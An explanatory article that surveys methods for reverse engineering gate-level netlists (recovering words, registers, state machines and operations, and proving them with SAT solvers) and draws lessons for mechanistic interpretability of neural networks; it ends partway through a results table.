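# Reverse engineering chips from their gates and finding hardware Trojans: what it shows about interpreting neural networks

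## What is a gate-level netlist, and why compare it with a neural network?

A gate-level netlist is a list of every logic gate in a digital circuit, every element that stores a bit, and every wire between them. Engineers seldom write one by hand. They write readable code, and software turns it into gates. In hardware reverse engineering, an analyst starts from the gates and works out what the circuit does, or looks for something malicious hidden in it. Researchers have published on the subject for more than two decades, and *SoK*, a survey of that literature by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), covers 187 peer-reviewed papers.

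People who study neural networks have a problem that looks similar. Anyone with a trained network's files can read every number in it, but the files don't explain what the numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by tracing the network's behaviour to the computations inside it, and its practitioners often describe their work as reverse engineering. Chips are a sensible place to learn what reverse engineering can achieve, because analysts have practised it on them for a long time, with the parts in plain view and often with a way to check the answer.

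### From a line of code to a list of gates

Designers describe a circuit in register-transfer level code (RTL), which sets out what values the circuit stores and how it computes the next ones. Here is one line of it, in the language Verilog:

```
always @(posedge clk) q <= sel ? b : a;
```

Suppose `a`, `b` and `q` are four bits wide and `sel` is a single bit. At each clock tick, `q` takes the value of `b` if `sel` is 1 and the value of `a` if `sel` is 0. A group of bits that the design treats as one value is called a *word*, so `q` is a four-bit word.

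Synthesis automatically translates such code into an optimised netlist. The manual of Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, lists the usual phases. The program reads the design, converts it into word-level logic and registers, optimises those, breaks them into operations on single bits, optimises again, and maps the result onto a cell library, the catalogue of components available for a particular kind of chip. The example line starts as a four-bit selector, or multiplexer, feeding a four-bit register, and ends as gates and flip-flops. A *gate* computes a simple function of a few bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A *flip-flop* stores one bit from one clock cycle to the next.

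With only the simplest gates in the catalogue, each bit of the selector becomes (`a` AND NOT `sel`) OR (`b` AND `sel`). All four bits can share the gate that inverts `sel`, which makes one NOT, eight ANDs, four ORs and four flip-flops, seventeen parts in all. Take away the names, and the logic for one bit looks like this:

```
assign w3a = ~w91;
assign w07 = w5c & w3a;
assign wd2 = w18 & w91;
assign w6e = w07 | wd2;
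always @(posedge w00) wb4 <= w6e;
```

Here `w91` is the signal formerly named `sel`, and `wb4` is one bit of `q`. The other three bits may be thousands of lines away. No line marks the four bits as a single number or records which is the highest.

*Teaching Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Wiesen, Becker and colleagues, 2019) lists the losses as names and comments, the boundaries of modules (the named blocks into which designers divide a circuit), and the hierarchy of modules within modules. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) adds data types and the order of the bits within a word. Engineers call a netlist without names or module boundaries *flat*.

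Optimisation then changes even the pattern that remains. If `b` were fixed at zero in some chip, the synthesis program would drop half the gates above and reduce each bit to `a` AND NOT `sel`, so the same line of code can produce quite different gates in two designs. Synthesis programs also merge logic across module boundaries and duplicate sub-circuits whose output drives many others. Klix and colleagues, working on a small programmable chip from an iPhone 7, had to extract 1,619 multiplexers from larger logic functions and removed 353 duplicate gates before most of their analysis.

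*RTLREX* (2026) notes that synthesis preserves a circuit's function but can obscure its arithmetic and control structure. For any sequence of inputs, the seventeen parts store the same values as the original line. The analyst has only this function to work with, and it doesn't determine the designer's text. *RTLREX* points out that the same function can be written in RTL in many equivalent forms, such as an algebraic expression or a table of cases. The comments and original wording can't be recovered, so the most an analyst can produce is a readable description that behaves identically.

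### The parts of a circuit, and how to compare two of them

In the example, the register and its selector belong to the *datapath*, the part of a circuit that computes on words. Whatever drives `sel` belongs to the *control logic*, which determines which computation happens when. Control logic is often a *finite state machine* (FSM), a circuit that moves between a limited number of stored states, such as "waiting", "loading" and "sending". RTL keeps these machines separate from one another and from the datapath. Klix and colleagues report that in a netlist, it is often impossible to tell where one machine ends.

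Netlists do offer one natural unit of analysis, the *logic cone*. A flip-flop's logic cone contains every gate reached by following the wires backwards from its input until each path ends at another flip-flop or an input of the chip. For one bit of `q`, the cone has three inputs and four gates (an OR, two ANDs and the NOT). These inputs and gates fully determine the bit's next value.

Three inputs allow eight combinations, so a person can check a claim about this cone by hand. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits and about 18 quintillion combinations, so engineers use a *SAT solver*, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds an input that satisfies it or proves that none exists. To compare two circuits, they connect both to the same inputs and have the solver search for a case in which the outputs differ. The solver either finds a counterexample that the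 engineers can study or proves that the circuits are equivalent. This is called *equivalence checking*, and it is harder when the circuits store bits, because a difference may appear only after a long sequence of inputs. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) used language models to rewrite netlists as readable code and required the code to produce the same outputs as the netlist in every cycle after a reset, whatever the inputs.

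They also note that a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist passes this test too. Equivalence checking can therefore prove that a description is correct, but not that it explains anything.

### Where netlists come from

The easiest way to get a netlist is to be in the supply chain. An integrator, a company that assembles circuit blocks bought from others, may receive one directly. A foundry, the factory that makes the chip, receives the physical layout. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues note in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) that the netlist can be derived directly from this layout. Wiesen and colleagues also mention bribery and theft as ways to get a netlist.

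An analyst who has only the finished chip must remove its package, usually with acid, strip the chip layer by layer, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then stitches the pictures together, recognises the standard components and traces the wires between them. According to *HAWKEYE* (Leander, Paar and colleagues, 2024), the process takes weeks or months and is prone to errors, though several firms sell it as a service. Academic researchers are well behind the industry. Most of the work in Karadağ and colleagues' survey dealt with manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, and only four papers dealt with more recent ones. The public literature is a poor guide to what well-funded firms or intelligence services can do.

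Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are much easier targets. An FPGA is a ready-made chip that loads a configuration file to set its circuit, and an analyst who understands the file format can convert the file back into a netlist. Klix and colleagues did this for the FPGA that controls the iPhone's vibration feedback. They found its configuration file in the phone's openly available firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates. The public database of the file format was incomplete, so 36 wires had no source or no destination, and the team repaired them by hand.

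So calling chips "fully visible" is slightly idealised. A foundry's netlist is exact, but one rebuilt from photographs may contain mistakes, and Karadağ and colleagues complain that nearly all published analysis methods assume there are none. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here if the owner gives them the network's weights, because the weights file is the network itself, not a reconstruction.

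*A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) describes extracting a netlist as well established and the next stage, working out what the netlist is for, as full of open questions. Much of the difficulty comes from size. Leander and colleagues recall that an earlier team recovered the secret cipher of the Mifare Classic, a contactless card, from a netlist of only 400 gates, which the team could read by hand. Ordinary chips today have at least a few hundred thousand gates, and those in phones and laptops often have hundreds of millions.

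Analysts study a netlist to recover what the circuit does or to find something that should not be there, such as a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that usually stays dormant until a rare trigger switches it on. Doing one job does not always require doing the other. Somebody who wants to copy an algorithm can stop once the algorithm is clear, but somebody who wants to certify that a chip is clean must also check the rest of the chip, since a Trojan might be there. Yet an analyst who understands very little of the surrounding circuit could still find a Trojan with a recognisable shape. Interpretability researchers likewise want to explain how a network does what it does and to find out whether it contains behaviour that nobody wanted.

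### The comparison with neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit the data. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. A *feature* is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally. A vision network may have one feature that responds to curves and another that responds to cars. In interpretability research, a *circuit* is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable step of the computation.

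A neural network and a netlist are both graphs of simple units whose individual behaviour is known. An analyst can run either one on any input, record every intermediate value, and remove any part to see what breaks. But a complete list of parts doesn't explain either one. The wire `w6e` has meaning only through what the rest of the circuit does with it, and the same is true of a neuron in its network.

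The best-known version of the reverse-engineering analogy is about software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program, the machine-readable file that a compiler produces from a programmer's code. In this analogy, the weights correspond to the program file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations (the values that neurons take on a given input) to the computer's memory, and features to variables.

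Olah, an interpretability researcher, uses the analogy to explain how people might understand a large network even though they can't try every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The same is true of programs, but people can reverse engineer them because the code is a finite description of behaviour over an enormous range of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, and could serve the same purpose "if we can somehow understand them". He concludes that the central task is to break a network's activations into pieces that a person can understand separately, as a reverse engineer divides a program's memory into variables. He thinks understanding a network depends on finding these pieces, and that modules are helpful but not essential.

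In a chip, the netlist corresponds to the program file and a word corresponds to a variable. Olah's central task is then like recovering `q` from four unlabelled flip-flops. Despite the analogy, a neural network may not have a counterpart of `q` that anyone can isolate. Olah points to neurons that do not correspond to any single feature, which researchers often explain by superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons.

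*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a set of notes by Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the goal, and that doing so would be a massive waste of time. They guess at what a program must be doing, look for telltale patterns, and examine closely only the part they care about. For instance, a block of floating-point multiplication near image-handling code is probably decompressing a picture. One large difference recorded in the notes is that software stores its inputs in standard, familiar ways, whereas finding how a network represents anything takes a great deal of effort.

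Yona also works on hardware, but the notes contain only a short passage on it, about attacks from outside, such as reducing a processor's power supply so that it fails to read a stored password. They don't mention netlists. Another forum post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, contrasts reverse engineering with engineering in general, without focusing on either software or hardware.

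*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) compares a chip with the brain by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn while the chip tried to start three games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors mattered to only one game. They perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

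Their result shows that an observer with complete data and unlimited experiments can still misunderstand how a system works. It does not show that chips can't be understood, since engineering students learn how this kind of processor works, and Jonas and Kording did not try the methods that netlist analysts use. The warning still applies to interpretability researchers, because they also switch off parts of networks and draw conclusions from what fails.

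Neural networks are worth comparing with hardware as well as software because a netlist, like a file of weights, lacks many of the clues found in a program. Program files often contain labels, data types and readable text, and Leander and colleagues stress that a netlist has none of these. They add that software methods do not simply carry over to netlists. They cite a team that suspected a chip contained TETRA, a family of secret radio ciphers, but deliberately avoided reverse engineering it because software versions were so much easier to attack. A netlist is still easier to interpret than a network in one important way, since engineers designed the circuit in words and modules before synthesis scattered them among individual gates.

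Some interpretability researchers have a very ambitious aim, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, describes as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. In 2019, Fyrbiak and colleagues made a similarly ambitious claim about hardware, that reverse engineering a chip always succeeds given sufficient resources and the only question is how many resources it takes. They stated this as a premise and did not demonstrate it. In 2026, Karadağ and colleagues found that the last step, making sense of a recovered algorithm in its context, was still largely unexplored and relied on manual work by experts. Does the hardware record as a whole give reason to expect that neural networks can be fully explained?

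## How are words and registers recovered from single gates?

An analyst first tries to recover the words from a flat netlist. Karadağ and colleagues note that many methods assume every bit of a word undergoes the same computation, so the logic around each bit should look alike. This is an assumption about designers, since Boolean logic does not require a circuit to repeat itself. Someone who writes one line of code for a 32-bit register is asking for the same small circuit 32 times, and synthesis usually produces something close to 32 copies. Whether the same approach could work on a system that nobody wrote depends on whether that system also repeats itself.

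### Matching the slices of a register

Take a four-bit register that loads `a` when a signal `s` is 1 and loads `b` when `s` is 0. (This is the register from the previous section with `a` and `b` swapped.) The next value of bit *i* is

```
d_i = (s AND a_i) OR (NOT s AND b_i)
```

Engineers call each copy of this one-bit circuit a *bit slice*. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, find slices by listing the *cuts* of every gate. A cut is a set of wires further back in the circuit whose values determine the gate's output. For the OR gate at the end of a slice, the outputs of the two AND gates form one cut, and `s`, `a_i` and `b_i` form another. The program builds each gate's list from the lists of the gates that feed it, and keeps only cuts of six wires or fewer. Gates had 15 to 35 such cuts on average.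 Allowing more than six wires makes the lists much longer, and most of the common slices need fewer than six.

For each cut, the program then works out the gate's output for every combination of values on the cut's wires. If the inputs are ordered `s`, `a_i`, `b_i`, the outputs for 000 through 111 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. All four bits of the register give this truth table. The program doesn't know which of the three wires is the select signal, so it treats two tables as equal if reordering the inputs turns one into the other.

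A large chip contains many gates with this truth table, most of them unrelated, so the program groups the slices that share a select wire. Here all four share `s`, so they become one four-bit multiplexer, and the four flip-flops it feeds become a register. In a floating-point unit of 14,291 gates, Subramanyan and colleagues found 140 multiplexers this way, as well as 39 registers. Slices can also form a chain, with the output of one feeding the next, as the carry does in an adder. Such a chain shows which operation the slices perform as well as which bits belong to the same word.

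The four slices of the select register are interchangeable, so their structure doesn't show which bit is the highest. An adder's bits do have an order, because the carry runs from the lowest bit to the highest. Subramanyan and colleagues could sometimes work out the order of a register's bits by tracing an adder's ordered word through the logic to the register.

Comparing truth tables instead of gates lets a program recognize the same multiplexer whether it is built from AND and OR gates or entirely from NAND gates. Truth tables don't help when synthesis has simplified only one of the bits. If `b_3` were always 0, for example, synthesis would simplify the top slice, so it would no longer match the other three.

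Grouping by a shared wire can also put too many gates in one group. Two four-bit registers that use the same `s` come out as a single eight-bit one, and many gates end up in several proposed groups. In an 8051 microcontroller, the program proposed 304 registers. An optimisation step then chose a set of non-overlapping components that covered as many gates as possible, which left 17 registers. Covering the most gates is a sensible rule, but the chosen groups may not be the ones the designer intended.

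### Following a known word through the logic

An analyst who has found a few words can use them to find others. *WordRev* (2013) introduced a set of methods for deriving word-level structure from gates and tested them on a chip of about 400,000 cells. Subramanyan and colleagues adopted its technique for propagating a word from one place in the circuit to another.

Suppose the analyst already knows that the four wires of `a` form a word. The program guesses a target by collecting gates driven by those wires that are of the same type and connected in the same way. To check the guess, it simulates the circuit with symbols in place of some bits. It sets each bit of `a` to *D*, which stands for "0 or 1, whichever this bit is", and most other inputs to *X*, for unknown. Then it tries fixed values on up to three control wires that the target gates share.

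When `s` is 1, the first half of the slice is 1 AND *D*, which is *D*, and the second half is 0 AND *X*, which is 0 whatever *X* is. Their OR is *D*. This holds for all four bits, so `d` carries the word `a` whenever `s` is 1, and `d` must itself be a word. When `s` is 0, the output is *X*, so the test fails. The program can repeat the process forwards from `d`, or work backwards from a word to whatever feeds it.

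Because *D* stands for both values, one simulation covers every number that `a` could hold, which proves the conclusion about `d` for that setting of `s`. But the check doesn't test whether the bits in the starting group belong together. If the analyst has wrongly grouped four unrelated bits, the program can carry that mistake forward just as it would a real word.

### A counter breaks the assumption

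A counter is plainly a word, but its bits do not all undergo the same computation. In a four-bit counter that advances when `en` is 1, each bit flips when all the bits below it are 1:

```
q0' = q0 XOR en
q1' = q1 XOR (en AND q0)
q2' = q2 XOR (en AND q0 AND q1)
q3' = q3 XOR (en AND q0 AND q1 AND q2)
```

The prime marks the value after the next clock tick. The four bits depend on two, three, four and five inputs respectively, so their truth tables have different numbers of rows. If synthesis keeps a chain in which each bit passes a carry to the next, the pieces of that chain will match. An optimised circuit may instead compute each condition directly, without a chain.

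The counter's bits depend on each other in a nested pattern. `q0` affects all four bits, `q1` affects itself and the two above it, `q2` affects itself and `q3`, and `q3` affects only itself. Subramanyan and colleagues draw a graph of which flip-flops feed which, then search it for sets with exactly this pattern. The pattern also gives the order of the bits, which the select register did not.

Other circuits have the same pattern. In an accumulator, which keeps adding incoming numbers to a running total, a carry can travel from any bit to every higher one. So the program also checks what each bit computes. For every bit in a counter, if all the lower bits are 1, the next value is `en` when the bit itself is 0 and NOT `en` when it is 1. A SAT solver checks that the functions left after fixing these values are the same across the whole set. In an accumulator they would differ, because each bit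 also depends on its own digit of the incoming number.

The check found five counters in the 8051. It also needs more computation than any other part of the toolbox, and on a chip with 375,000 logic elements it ran out of time until the researchers divided the chip into its seven main blocks. Somebody had to think of counters in advance and write a search for them. A similar search finds shift registers, in which each bit moves along one place at every tick. These methods would all miss a kind of word that nobody has thought of and whose bits do not repeat.

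### Grouping flip-flops by what surrounds them

Another way to find words is to look at how the flip-flops are connected, ignoring what the logic computes. Bits of one register usually share a clock, an enable signal and a reset. They also tend to share the registers they receive data from and send data to. *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool based on these clues.

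DANA first removes all the gates, keeping only the flip-flops, and draws an arrow from one flip-flop to another wherever a signal can get from the first to the second through logic alone. It then requires all the flip-flops in a proposed register to have the same clock and control signals and to belong to the same stage, meaning roughly that data reaches them at the same step on its way through the circuit.

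At the start, every flip-flop is a group of its own. DANA has nine procedures, which the researchers call passes, for changing the groups:

- Four passes merge groups that have the same predecessors or the same successors, either once or repeatedly until nothing changes.
- Two passes merge groups whose flip-flops have matching numbers of predecessors or successors.
- One pass merges groups with the same clock and control signals.
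- Two passes split a group whose members have different predecessors or successors.

DANA runs every available pair of these passes, which produces many competing groupings, and counts how often each group appears in them. Among the groups within 10% of the highest count, it picks the one that would leave the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. It discards whatever conflicts with that choice and picks again until it has processed every flip-flop. It then starts another round from the result, and stops when a round produces the same grouping as an earlier one.

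The select register shows why the rounds are needed. At first, the bits of `q` have different predecessors, since `q_0` receives data from `a_0` and `b_0` while `q_1` receives it from `a_1` and `b_1`. Once earlier passes have grouped the bits of `a` and the bits of `b`, all four bits of `q` have the same predecessors and can be merged. But the vote is weighted against groups of fewer than eight, so a four-bit register is harder for DANA than a wide one. Albartus and colleagues weighted it this way because most data flows through larger registers, while small ones tend to handle control. They stress that the user has no thresholds to set, but the 10% and the eight are in effect thresholds that they set themselves.

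They tested DANA on nine open-source designs, each synthesised once for a custom chip and once for an FPGA. For the answer key they used the original signal names, which DANA did not use. They report two scores. *Purity* falls when a group mixes bits from different registers, but it would be perfect if every flip-flop sat alone. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) also falls when a real register ends up in pieces, and reaches 1 only for a perfect match. The user can optionally tell DANA which register sizes to expect, perhaps from a datasheet. These are the results for six of the custom-chip versions:

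| Design | Flip-flops | NMI, without sizes | NMI, with sizes | Purity, without sizes | Purity, with sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | 6,720 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| DES cipher | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| SHA-3 hash function | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RSA encryption | 8,715 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ibex processor | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
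| OpenTitan security chip | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

DANA scored an NMI of at least 0.90 on 13 of the 18 netlists without any hint about register sizes. Some of the poor scores still came from useful groupings. In DES, DANA merged a 56-bit key register with two 32-bit halves of the data, making one 120-bit register in each of the cipher's 16 rounds, so an analyst could still see the rounds. When given the expected sizes, it separated the three registers cleanly. Albartus and colleagues also point out that an analyst working on an unknown chip has no correct grouping to compare against and so can't compute a score.

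The sizes of recovered registers and the connections between them can suggest what the registers hold before anyone examines individual gates. OpenTitan's public documentation lists an AES-256 cipher, so the chip should contain a 256-bit key and a 128-bit state. Albartus and colleagues found a 256-bit register that fed itself and a 128-bit register, but received nothing back from the smaller one. They took these for the key and the state, and the specification confirmed it. In another module, they expected a single 512-bit buffer where DANA had found sixteen 32-bit registers, and the specification matched DANA's result. To look for the processor's program counter, they set DANA to favour 31-bit registers, which cut the search from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

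DANA's results got worse when it also grouped flip-flops by the shape of the logic between them, which is close to what bit-slice matching relies on. Slices may still be useful, because DANA used only their shape and not their truth tables. But the result suggests that synthesis may preserve the connections between registers better than the logic inside them.

Some clues come from outside the logic. Flip-flops of one register usually sit close together on a custom chip, but DANA does not use their positions. FPGAs often perform arithmetic with dedicated carry wiring. In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, Narayanan, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues use this wiring to detect words.

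Researchers have also begun to replace hand-written tests of similarity with learned ones. ReBERT (2025) starts from BERT, a language model that turns a sequence of symbols into numerical representations, and trains it further on circuits. According to *RTLREX*, ReBERT identifies which bits belong together, which reveals the operands of a computation, but it does not reconstruct the readable code. With a learned test, nobody has to specify in advance how alike two bits must look. However, a learned similarity score is not a proof, and the function of a proposed word still has to be checked separately, as it was with the counter.

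### Telling control from data

Small groups of flip-flops and lone flip-flops are often the most interesting, because they may hold the state of a finite state machine. To reconstruct the machine, an analyst has to identify those flip-flops. The oldest test looks for feedback. A machine's next state depends on its current state, so each state bit should lie on a loop that leads back to itself. Many data registers also lie on such loops, including counters and any register that keeps its old value by feeding its output back through a multiplexer. Some later methods therefore discard candidates that never affect a control signal, such as the select input of a multiplexer.

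Methods for recovering words usually assume that the bits of a data word resemble one another. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, by Meade, Jin and colleagues, uses the same assumption to find control logic, since a flip-flop that resembles no other is probably control. Their tool, RELIC, rewrites the logic in terms of AND, OR and NOT, then gives every pair of flip-flops a similarity score. Two gates of different types score 0. If the types match, RELIC compares the gates' inputs in the same way, going back a set number of steps, and pairs up as many similar inputs as it can. The score is the number of pairs divided by the number of inputs on the gate that has more. Two slices of the select register score 1. RELIC classifies flip-flops with enough close matches as data and the rest as control.

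The counter is a problem here too, because its higher bits need ANDs with more inputs. Its bits can therefore score poorly when compared with one another and end up on the control list.

RELIC found every control register in the netlists that Meade and colleagues tested, but it also flagged many data registers. Overall accuracy was 100% on an AES cipher with 3,968 registers and 79.6% on a small serial-port circuit with 59, where RELIC flagged about a third of the registers although only a tenth were control registers. The user also has to choose how far back to look and how much similarity to require, and Meade and colleagues changed these settings for the 8051. They knew which registers to look for, but someone with an unknown chip would have no way of telling which settings were right.

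*ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021) avoids the thresholds by training a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input and passes information between neighbouring nodes. Each node is a gate or flip-flop, described by features including its type, its number of connections, the types of gates nearby and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Control registers should lie on these paths more often because they send signals to many parts of the circuit. After training on labelled circuits, the network classifies the flip-flops in a new one.

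ReIGNN then corrects some of the network's mistakes by looking at *strongly connected components*, which are sets of circuit elements in which a signal can travel from any element to any other. The two steps together correctly identified 97.7% of state registers on average, and the balanced accuracy, which gives state and data registers equal weight, was 96.5%. A state machine often shares its component with other registers, so finding the component doesn't always isolate the machine. Suppose a state machine drives the counter's `en` signal and moves to its next state when the counter reaches 15. The machine and the counter affect each other, so they belong to the same component. If the machine also drives `s`, and its next step depends on whether `q` is zero, the select register belongs to that component too.

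A few connections like these can join most of a design into one large component. Karadağ and colleagues report that this often happens in real designs, with control and datapath ending up in the same component, although several published methods assume that it won't. Meade and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every register is in one component and the feedback test cannot identify any data registers. ReIGNN's correction would also have little effect in that case, and the classification would depend on the neural network alone.

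It is hard to tell how much better the newer classifiers are. Different papers use different circuits and report different scores, and Karadağ and colleagues rarely saw a technique compared quantitatively with earlier ones. *RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a graph neural network that found all the state registers, with an average accuracy of 88.37%. Its average precision was 30.49%, so roughly seven in ten of the registers it flagged were not state registers. The flagged registers can serve as a shortlist, but a person or another program still has to find the state machine among them.

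## How are recovered words matched to operations and proved correct?

Suppose an analyst has recovered three 32-bit words from a netlist and knows that the third depends on the first two. The third may be their sum, their difference or something less familiar. To find out, the analyst guesses an operation and then tries to prove that the gates perform it. Interpretability researchers have good reason to want proofs like this, because a successful one covers every input, including those nobody tested.

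### Comparing a block with known components

A program first has to cut the relevant gates out of the netlist. Subramanyan and colleagues take the largest piece of logic that has two known words as inputs and a third as its output. This block often also has a few *side inputs*, such as a control signal that selects between adding and subtracting. The program then compares the block with a library of adders, subtractors, shifters and other common components. A counter stores its value, so the analyst treats its current value as an input to the block and its next value as the output.

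A program can compare graph structure by searching the netlist for a copy of the library component, gate for gate and wire for wire. According to Karadağ and colleagues, early researchers tried this, but it took so much computation that later ones measured how similar two graphs are instead. An exact match also depends on the component's design. A simple adder passes the carry from each bit to the next, while a faster one computes several carries at once. The two give the same sums with quite different gates, so the library would need an entry for each.

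Comparing by function avoids this, as it did for bit slices. Some components don't need a library entry, because a short list of properties defines them. A decoder, for instance, switches on one of several output wires depending on the number it receives. Subramanyan and colleagues accept a block as a decoder if each output is 1 for some input and no two outputs are ever 1 together.

### Proving that two circuits agree

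Engineers run the equivalence check described in the first section by joining the block and a reference adder into one circuit with shared inputs, called a *miter*. They feed each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and combine the XOR outputs with an OR gate. The miter's output is 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs, so the SAT solver looks for an input that makes it 1.

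The solver needs a formula, which it gets by turning every wire into a variable and every gate into a few conditions. An AND gate with inputs `x` and `y` and output `z` becomes three:

```
(NOT z) OR x
(NOT z) OR y
z OR (NOT x) OR (NOT y)
```

The first two conditions force `x` and `y` to be 1 whenever `z` is 1, and the third forces `z` to be 1 whenever both inputs are. The solver picks a value for some variable, works out what follows, and goes back to change its choice when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the cause of each contradiction so it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason. If it runs out of choices, no input makes the miter output 1, and the two circuits are equivalent.

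In the select register from the previous section, the next value of one bit is (`s` AND `a`) OR (NOT `s` AND `b`). An analyst might guess (`s` AND `a`) OR `b`, which is right for seven of the eight possible inputs. The solver finds the eighth, `s` = 1, `a` = 0, `b` = 1, where the register loads 0 and the guess gives 1. In a block with 64 input bits, a guess could be wrong for only a few combinations, and random testing would almost certainly miss them.

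A block with side inputs, such as control signals, may match a reference operation only under some settings of those inputs. For example, an arithmetic unit that can add or subtract is not equivalent to an adder, but it behaves like one when its control signals are set to add. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore check whether any one setting of the side inputs makes the block and the reference agree for all values of the two words. They used this check to identify the 8-bit arithmetic unit of an 8051 microcontroller, which adds, subtracts, rotates and negates under different settings. Matching bit slices could not have found this unit. The check required them to know which operations to look for and how wide the inputs were, and they took both from the processor's published instruction set.

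Such a proof establishes only that the block adds when the control signals have a particular value. It doesn't establish that the rest of the chip ever sets them to that value, or what the block does when they have a different one.

### Which wire is the lowest bit?

The comparison so far assumes that the analyst knows which wire of the block corresponds to which wire of the reference. But a program that groups 32 wires into a word often can't determine which of them is the lowest bit, and 32 wires have more than 10^35 possible orders. If the program connects them to the reference adder in the wrong order, the solver will report a difference even though the block is an adder.

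Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, in *Template-based circuit understanding*, make the order part of the question:

```
there is an ordering P and a control setting C such that
for all values of the inputs:
    block(inputs, C) = reference(P(inputs))
```

They also let the order of the outputs vary. In the formula, "there is" comes before "for all", so a single ordering must work for every input. If the two were swapped, the program could use a different ordering for each input, and a block that is not an adder might pass because some ordering happens to give the right sum each time.

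An ordinary SAT solver can only determine whether some set of values satisfies a formula, so Gascón and colleagues use two solvers in a loop. The first proposes an ordering and a control setting. The second searches for input values that make the block and the reference produce different outputs under that proposal. If it finds none, this proves the proposal correct. Otherwise, the first solver must account for those values in its next proposal.

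Suppose the block adds 1 to a four-bit number, the order of the outputs is known, and the four input wires are `p`, `q`, `r` and `t`. The first solver proposes that `p` is the lowest bit. The second solver sets `p` to 1 and the rest to 0. If `p` were the lowest bit, the input would be 1 and the output would be 2. The block outputs 3, so the input must be 2 and `p` must be the second-lowest bit. This counterexample rules out 18 of the 24 orderings, including the 6 that make `p` the lowest bit and also the 12 that make it one of the two highest.

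Gascón and colleagues also rule out many orderings before the loop starts by counting how many outputs each input can affect. In the example, the lowest bit can change all four outputs, the next three, and so on down to the highest, which can change only one, so the counts alone determine the order. In other circuits, several wires may have the same count, and the solvers have to work out their order.

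The reference doesn't have to be a finished component either. The analyst can write a *template*, such as "this block adds two words under one control setting and compares them under another", and leave the solvers to find the settings and the orderings. Templates are useful because real designs contain many operations that no library would include. One test circuit is a 22-bit counter that restarts after 3,145,728 steps and has reset and pause inputs. A designer could describe it in fewer than ten lines of code.

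The tests were 40 matching problems. Half had no solution, and for those the solver had to prove that no ordering worked. The best configuration solved 37 of the 40 within an hour each. The same solver solved 29 with a different encoding of the orderings and its default search settings. Of three general-purpose solvers for formulas of this type, one solved three problems and the other two solved none.

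It takes less computation to work out the order of the bits from a few well-chosen tests and leave the proof until afterwards. Soeken, Sterin and colleagues, in *Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering*, explain how this works for an adder. Each input wire, when switched on alone, switches on one output. Two inputs that switch on the same output must have the same place value, one from each operand. Switching on both produces a carry, which switches on the next output up. Repeating this gives the order of all the bits. It can't show which of the two wires belongs to which operand, but swapping them would not change the sum.

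Their program simulates the block with, for example, every combination of one or two inputs switched on, and builds a graph that links each test to the inputs and outputs that are 1. It then searches this graph for a copy of the library component's graph, which requires no reasoning specific to adders. The program found 32-bit components in blocks with more than 300 inputs. For one operation of a small arithmetic unit, finding and proving the match took 6.9 seconds, against 361.3 seconds with the quantified formula. But it has to try every control setting separately. On a circuit with 34 control inputs, it ran out of time after an hour, while the quantified formula took 35.5 seconds.

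The tests also have to suit the operation. Switching on a single input of a multiplier leaves one operand at zero, so the product is always zero and the test gives no information. Soeken and colleagues got several wrong matches for multipliers until they added tests in which every input but one is 1.

### How many gates end up in a component?

Subramanyan and colleagues ran all their methods, including those described earlier for finding bit slices and counters, on eight netlists. They measured *coverage*, the share of gates that the program placed in a recognised component, counting each gate only once.

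| Design | Gates | Flip-flops and latches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip router | 896 | 182 | 64% |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 108 | 45% |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 237 | 62% |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 243 | 61% |
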